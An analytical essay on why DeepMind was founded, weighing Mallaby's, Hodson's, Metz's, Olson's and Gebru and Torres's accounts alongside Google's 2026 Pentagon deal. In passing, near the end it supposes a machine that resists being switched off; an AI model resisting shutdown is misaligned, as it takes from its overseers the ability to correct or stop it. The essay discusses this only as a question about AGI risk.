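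On 27 April 2026 Google amended its contract with the Pentagon to allow classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that the contract permits "all lawful use" of Gemini and that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A Google spokesperson said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse such a deal, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026).

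Alex Turner, then a researcher at DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage". In its new principles, Google promised to weigh the benefits and risks of specific work, but it may not know what those are if the army's uses are secret. Turner said that before the deal he had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for an internal body to review military contracts. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, but Turner had received no decision by the time Google signed. Turner later resigned.

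It isn't clear when the 2014 ban on military use formally ended. DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023 had already made its technology hard to separate from the rest of Google's. But DeepMind builds Gemini, which the American military can now use for classified work, so the ban no longer has any practical effect. The founders may still have been sincere in 2014, since people can honestly change their minds about war in eleven years, and somebody who fears AGI might think it safest for democracies to build it first. Still, the ban was the condition that benefited the founders least, and one of the people who had demanded it helped announce the policy that replaced it.

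### What the founders gave up

The case for the founders' sincerity rests mostly on their persistence. They apparently refused a better offer in 2013, and they were still arguing with Google in 2021. Most entrepreneurs who sell a company take the money and either settle in or leave. The founders had little to gain commercially from a long quarrel with an owner that paid all their bills, and they could have dropped the matter after the SpaceX meeting without anyone outside noticing. They kept most of the effort secret, so they were not doing it for publicity.

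Critics can accept all of this and still say that the founders were fighting for control. Hassabis had wanted to keep his company independent long before Google became involved. Nearly every version of the plan would have given the founders more authority than they had, and they would probably have wanted most of it even if AGI were perfectly safe. They also chose to stay without the board rather than leave.

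The founders might not have separated the two motives. Someone who believes he is unusually careful will naturally think the world is safer with him in charge. He may be right, but an ambitious person would also believe this about himself, and nothing in the negotiations allows an independent check. A board with real power over the founders would have provided a way to check.

The sale is harder to defend as a safety measure. It gave the laboratory most determined to build AGI the computers and money of one of the world's richest companies, and it alarmed Musk enough that he helped start another laboratory. Google was already investing heavily in AI and would have continued without DeepMind, but the founders brought it one of the few teams in the world that was openly aiming at AGI. They did so before anyone had tested whether the safeguards would work.

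The sale also made the plan that Tallinn attributes to Hassabis harder to carry out, because DeepMind could no longer stop to work on safety without the consent of Google, which had bought it to make progress. The Review Agreement, at least as Hodson describes it, would not have helped much, because it gave the Ethics Board control of AGI once DeepMind had created it, and the plan required somebody to stop the work before then.

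## How historians, critics and participants explain the founding

Writers who agree about what happened in the Google sale still disagree about why DeepMind was founded. Besides Mallaby and Hodson, two journalists have written books that cover the founding. Cade Metz of the New York Times, who co-wrote the newspaper's article on the sale, published *Genius Makers* in 2021, and Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, published *Supremacy* in 2024. *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces AGI companies to a group of older ideologies.

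| Account | What explains DeepMind | Main evidence | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaby | Scientific curiosity, with concern for safety from the start | Over thirty hours with Hassabis and talks with about a hundred other people | A biographer who needed his subject's cooperation |
| Hodson | Ambition and a wish for control | 25 people, most of them anonymous | A journalist asking who would control AGI |
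| Metz | Rivalry among gifted researchers and rich companies | Interviews with more than 400 people over eight years | A reporter who covers these companies |
| Olson | Idealism that Google and Microsoft absorbed | Her reporting on DeepMind and OpenAI | The reporter who revealed DeepMind's failed bid for independence |
| Gebru and Torres | Belief in a utopia that machines will create | The movement's own writings | Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a critical paper, and Torres once belonged to the movement |

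### Mallaby's access to Hassabis

For almost three years, Mallaby often met Hassabis in an empty room above a north London pub, where they talked for two hours at a time. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he lost count after thirty hours and that the total may have been thirty-five. His other sources included people who had worked with Altman, though he didn't speak to Altman himself.

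Scott Hartley, an investor who invited Mallaby to address his fund's annual meeting, has said that Mallaby won Hassabis over with an argument about his own importance. If AI was going to matter as much as Hassabis claimed, Hassabis would inevitably become important, so he had better "control the narrative with a book". The wording may be Hartley's, but the argument describes an obvious reason for Hassabis to cooperate.

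Hassabis may also have had a veto over direct quotations. According to Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), he gave Mallaby interviews on that condition, though Mallaby could still use the information in them. The source is an online digest of an interview with Mallaby, probably the one he gave to the podcast Hidden Forces. It is weak evidence because it looks machine-written and is labelled "Confidence: Medium".

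Mallaby didn't mention a veto when he described the arrangement to the Council on Foreign Relations. He said he had let Hassabis read the book and comment on it, but was "not promising to change a comma". The two descriptions are compatible, because Hassabis could have approved quotations first and commented on the manuscript later. The condition is plausible, since journalists often accept such terms from people who would otherwise speak only off the record, but it needs confirmation from Mallaby.

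If Hassabis did have a veto over his quotations, the book's quotations from him about safety are all ones he was content to see in print, and readers can't tell what he removed. The lack of a quotation in which he admits to wanting power would then be very weak evidence that he didn't want it. But the veto would not have let him suppress facts. Mallaby wrote a whole chapter about Hassabis's attempts to get DeepMind out of Google, and told the Council that Hassabis "didn't like it".

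Sina's *《哈萨比斯：谷歌AI之脑》* (2026), a promotional article for the Chinese edition, calls the book the world's only officially authorised biography of Hassabis, whereas Mallaby calls it independent. "Authorised" may mean only that Hassabis cooperated, which he clearly did. Fortune (2026) reported that he appeared beside Mallaby at a London event about the book.

Mallaby also quotes DeepMind's original business plan, a more useful source than recollections. The plan criticised the "mistaken yet highly influential" idea that language is intelligence expressed. Mallaby has therefore apparently seen at least part of the document that, according to Suleyman, mentioned safety and ethics. The quotation neither supports nor undermines Suleyman's claim, because it comes from a chapter about language models, where a passage on safety would have been out of place.

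### Safety "baked into" the company

Mallaby writes that concern for safety was "baked into" DeepMind before it began. He gives great weight to Legg's 2009 lecture and describes Hassabis's belief in a "singleton", one laboratory that would build AGI for humanity and make sure it was safe before releasing it. According to Rosa Del Mar's digest, Mallaby says this idea became implausible once OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so Hassabis presumably held it before then, though perhaps not as early as 2010.

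Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis "really does care about safety". He attributed this to a religious upbringing, which had made being good to other people important to Hassabis's sense of himself. As evidence that he had not simply believed what he was told, Mallaby described a children's birthday party where a friend of his, a publisher who had never written code, advised Hassabis to make two AI systems play against each other. AlphaGo had already learned by playing against copies of itself, but Hassabis said the suggestion was a very good idea. The story shows that Hassabis is kind to amateurs, but it isn't evidence about whether he feared extinction in 2010.

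Mallaby's view of AI changed while he worked on the book. For the first couple of years, he assumed that machines cleverer than people would have no incentive to cause trouble. By September 2026, he was calling for urgent regulation in a Chatham House interview, *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). Because he has come to share the fear of AI, he may give too much weight to early signs of it in his subject.

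But even Mallaby does not present fear as Hassabis's main reason for building AGI. In a passage reproduced in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, he writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". *The Infinity Man*, a review in the computing newsletter The Chip Letter, quotes Hassabis explaining that he started a company because he thought it was "the best way to get the mission off the ground", as a university would not have given him the resources. In these passages, Hassabis pursues AGI because he wants to understand nature, and safety is at most a condition on how he does it.

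*Book Review* on the blog Digitopoly draws a simpler explanation from the same biography. By his mid-30s, Hassabis wanted to understand intelligence, had found academic laboratories too slow and felt at home in a start-up. The reviewer thinks these facts account for DeepMind's founding, its mission and its form as a company. This explains Hassabis's part without mentioning safety, but it explains Legg's less well, since he had been writing about the dangers of AGI for years.

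The main weakness of Mallaby's claim is that much of the evidence about Hassabis comes from conversations with Hassabis himself, which began more than a decade after the founding.

### Reviewers who dispute the portrait

The publisher of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis quotes admiring reviews from the Financial Times, The Times and The Economist, but several other reviewers think Mallaby liked Hassabis too much. The Chip Letter's reviewer suspects that he became "a little too close to his subject". The reviewer thinks Mallaby reassures readers that Hassabis would be a better person to build AGI than Musk or Altman, but doesn't answer whether anyone should build it. The reviewer still recommends the book and says it is not a hagiography, because Mallaby describes in painful detail how DeepMind fell behind OpenAI.

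In The Wire, Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain write that Mallaby's admiration "sometimes tips into advocacy". Their best example is his treatment of Suleyman's departure from DeepMind. Suleyman's own account differs sharply from Mallaby's, and Mohan and Chain think Mallaby treats the matter as settled. The dispute is relevant to the founding because Suleyman is the source for the claim that the first business plan dealt with safety. If Mallaby has sided with Hassabis against Suleyman, he may not weigh Suleyman's other memories fairly.

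Mallaby's framing also favours DeepMind in a chapter called "Out of Eden", a title given in a library catalogue's contents list for his book. The chapter describes how OpenAI's founding looked like the Fall to people who had hoped for a single careful laboratory. DeepMind's founders might well remember it that way, but Musk would say that the trouble began two years earlier, when the founders sold DeepMind to Google.

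The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) is much more hostile. The reviewer doubts that AGI is feasible and asks whether Hassabis, a talented showman, believes in it or is helping to sell a deception. If he doesn't believe in it, he can't have feared it either, and all his talk of danger was advertising. But the review offers no evidence that Hassabis has private doubts, and his history counts against the suggestion, since he was telling people about his plans for AI in 1997, when he had no AI company to promote.

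The same review cites a more useful detail from the biography, that Suleyman was dismayed by how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of his employees. If Suleyman is right, Hassabis may have misled both the people who remember him as worried about AGI and those who remember him as relaxed about it.

Knowles complains that Mallaby's biography has "wholeheartedly swallowed" the idea that AI will change everything. This criticizes Mallaby's beliefs about the technology, and it could be fair even if he has described Hassabis's motives correctly.

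### Ambition, rivalry and lost control

Hodson stresses ambition and control. In his account, Hassabis has always seen life as a game, and would win "the toughest game of all" if he created AGI inside Google but beyond its control. Hodson also thinks DeepMind used publicity to strengthen its position. In 2016 the company announced that it had cut Google's energy bill by 40%, but some insiders thought such boasts were overblown because Google had long used algorithms to run its data centres. DeepMind was careful about its image, so it might also have found a reputation for safety useful.

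Hodson and Mallaby agree that Hassabis wasn't after money. Hodson writes that money interests him only as a means to his life's work. Knowles reports that Hassabis made $136 million from the sale to Google. Yet in an exchange that The Chip Letter reproduces, Hassabis told Mallaby that he had lived in the same house for more than ten years, worked in its attic and had no holiday home or yacht. When Mallaby asked about scientific collectibles, Hassabis named only some first editions of papers by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worth about £5,000.

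Hodson's sources are his weak point. He spoke to current and former employees and investors, but hardly anyone worked at DeepMind in 2010, so few of them can have seen the founding. Some researchers understandably stayed anonymous because of strict non-disclosure agreements, but this means readers can't judge what each one had to gain. Hodson also says very little about Legg, the founder who feared AGI most. He calls Legg "AGI-obsessed" but doesn't mention his published warnings. Giving Legg so little attention made Hodson likely to find ambition at the centre of the story.

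In *Genius Makers*, Metz tells a wider story in which DeepMind is one of several groups competing for talent. His main characters are Hinton and other researchers who kept working on neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up. The Chip Letter's reviewer finds the book more detailed and somewhat more balanced than Mallaby's, but harder to read. In their 2023 newspaper article, Metz and his colleagues argued more pointedly that the people who say they fear AI most are among those most determined to build it, because each believes that only he can be trusted with it.

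Rivalry explains Musk and Altman's actions in 2015 very well, since they could point to a rival they distrusted. It fits DeepMind in 2010 less well, because Legg did not single out a rival in his early warnings. Rivalry can more easily explain why there are now so many AGI laboratories than why one of the first was founded.

Olson compares Hassabis with Altman in *Supremacy*. She argues that both began with grand hopes of improving the world but needed more money and computing power than they could raise alone, and their companies ended up serving Google and Microsoft. She is more worried about flawed and biased software that large companies spread for profit than about a rogue superintelligence. Her account fits the sale and the failed negotiations that followed. But it can't show which ideals the founders started with, because Google's ownership threatened Hassabis's hopes for science as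 much as it threatened any plan for safety.

### Did the warnings start the race?

Some people who fear AGI blame their own movement for DeepMind. The Singularity Institute and its supporters told clever and wealthy people that AGI was possible and would decide humanity's future. They meant this as a warning, but it also made AGI sound like the most important thing anyone could work on. They then ran a conference where believers could meet, and by one account Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel. Musk backed OpenAI because DeepMind's sale to Google alarmed him, and former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic. The founders of each laboratory hoped to be the careful ones, but they added to the competition that pushed all the laboratories to hurry.

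The Critic's reviewer, who thinks the danger is imaginary, gives a similar account. The reviewer says superintelligence was a fringe concern until Thiel, Musk, Page and the "rationalists", as Yudkowsky's followers call themselves, brought money to it, and that Hassabis used that network early to fund DeepMind. Since this sceptic agrees with people who fear AGI about the movement's influence, guilt or vanity inside the movement can't fully explain why people think it was influential.

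The case is strongest for OpenAI, which Altman proposed to Musk as a way to get ahead of Google. It is weaker for DeepMind because Hassabis had held his goal since his teens, Legg was inspired by Kurzweil, who was far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, and Thiel was impatient for AGI to arrive. The movement's main contribution in 2010 was probably the Summit.

The usual reply is that others would have built AGI anyway. Several of the most important steps towards today's AI had nothing to do with the movement. *Book Review* on Digitopoly points out that in 2009 the US National Science Foundation gave half a million dollars to Fei-Fei Li, whose labelled image collection, ImageNet, helped Hinton and his students make their 2012 breakthrough. The reviewer adds that Britain's public research funders gave Hassabis nothing. In 2017, Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, the design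 behind modern language models. Large companies would have wanted all this for their ordinary products.

This reply is good evidence that DeepMind was not necessary for AGI, but it also matters when AGI arrives. Suppose researchers would work out how to make AGI safe by 2033. They would be two years early if AGI arrived in 2035, but three years late if DeepMind and the laboratories it provoked brought it forward to 2030. These companies could also bring the safety solution forward, because they pay for safety research and build the systems that researchers need to study, but nobody knows which date has moved further.

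The reply that someone else would have built AGI anyway is also an awkward defense of the founders. If others would have built it just as soon and in much the same way, founding DeepMind did neither harm nor good. A founder who believes that careful people must get there first assumes that it matters who builds AGI and when, so he has to accept that his own company could make things worse.

Mallaby leans towards the view that the race was inevitable. In a passage quoted in The Chip Letter, he writes that after the release of ChatGPT, Hassabis had no more agency than anyone else in the race unless he quit. That may be true of 2022, when several strong laboratories were competing, but it is harder to believe of 2010, when hardly anyone was trying to build AGI and one well-funded company could change what others thought possible.

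### The ideological critique

Gebru and Torres think it is a mistake to separate Kurzweil's hopes from Yudkowsky's fears. They trace both to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These ideologies differ, but their followers broadly share a hope that technology will let people or their digital successors overcome human limits and, in many versions, spread through space.

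Gebru and Torres argue that people who build a bridge or a medical device can test whether it does its job safely because they know what it is for. AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can specify what to test. In their view, so many talented people pursue such a badly defined goal because the TESCREAL ideologies have led them to see AGI as the way to utopia.

They trace that vision to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", also led the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the old prejudices about who counts as intelligent survive among people who now want to build superior minds, and that talk of safety helps AI companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing.

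Fear fits this picture because only someone who expects a machine to have almost godlike power will think it could end the world. Most people who hold that fear still want a safe AGI, so they remain part of the project. Farrell (2026), reviewing Adam Becker's related critique *More Everything Forever* in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, notes that Yudkowsky, for example, has ambitions for humanity that include perfect health and immortality.

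Gebru and Torres's theory fits some of DeepMind's founders and backers better than others. Legg talked about radical life extension and gave his Halloween talk to transhumanists, and Thiel paid for the Singularity Summits. Suleyman has said that he was an effective altruist at Oxford, although his early career was about helping people in the present. The theory is hardest to apply to Hassabis. He came to AI through chess and games, and Mallaby writes that he was never part of the Singularity crowd. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, he told Mallaby that the true reason to build AI was "to draw closer to what might be called God", and Gebru and Torres could reasonably count that as the kind of hope they mean.

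Critics object that the label lumps together people who disagree. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who support a left-wing form of transhumanism, called an earlier version of the argument a conspiracy theory. The writer Ozy Brennan also criticised the grouping in the magazine Asterisk. Some of these people have indeed quarrelled, including Goertzel and the Singularity Institute's followers. But such disputes don't refute the theory, because people can quarrel bitterly and still share basic beliefs, as members of a religion sometimes do.

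A more serious objection is that the history of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. Huxley's eugenics deserves condemnation, but it isn't evidence about whether people could shut down a machine that resisted being switched off. Gebru and Torres may have explained why Legg took AGI risk seriously and still be wrong to dismiss it.

Their point about testing is harder to answer. Even Legg's measure of intelligence is a definition, not a usable test. DeepMind's gridworlds show that researchers can test for particular faults without listing every possible use of a program, but a program that passes may still fail at something nobody thought to test.

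### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Documents could settle some of these disagreements. Mallaby could probably clarify a good deal by publishing what the business plan contains about safety and saying whether Hassabis had a veto. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would show how much power the founders won from Google. No document can show whether someone else would have built AGI without DeepMind, although that is also a question of fact.

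Other disagreements arise because people define "safety" differently. Legg used the word for preventing extinction, and Suleyman used it for more immediate problems. For Gebru and Torres, a safe system is one that engineers can test for a defined purpose, so a company that sets out to build AGI is unsafe from the start, however worried its founders are. They could accept Mallaby's account of every event in the founding and still reject his claim that safety was baked in.

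The word "motive" causes just as much confusion. A cook who opens a restaurant because he wants to cook may also insist on a clean kitchen from the first day, and customers could fairly say that hygiene was baked into the business. Someone who opens a food-testing laboratory because people are being poisoned has a different motive, and would have no reason to open it if all food were safe. Mallaby's phrase could describe either kind of company.

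To tell which kind DeepMind was, it would help to know whether each founder would still have wanted to start it if he had been certain that AGI was harmless. Hodson's explanation needs a similar test, because a wish for control can come from ambition or from fear. Gebru and Torres ask why anyone thought AGI was worth building, and their answer could be right whichever motive the founders had.
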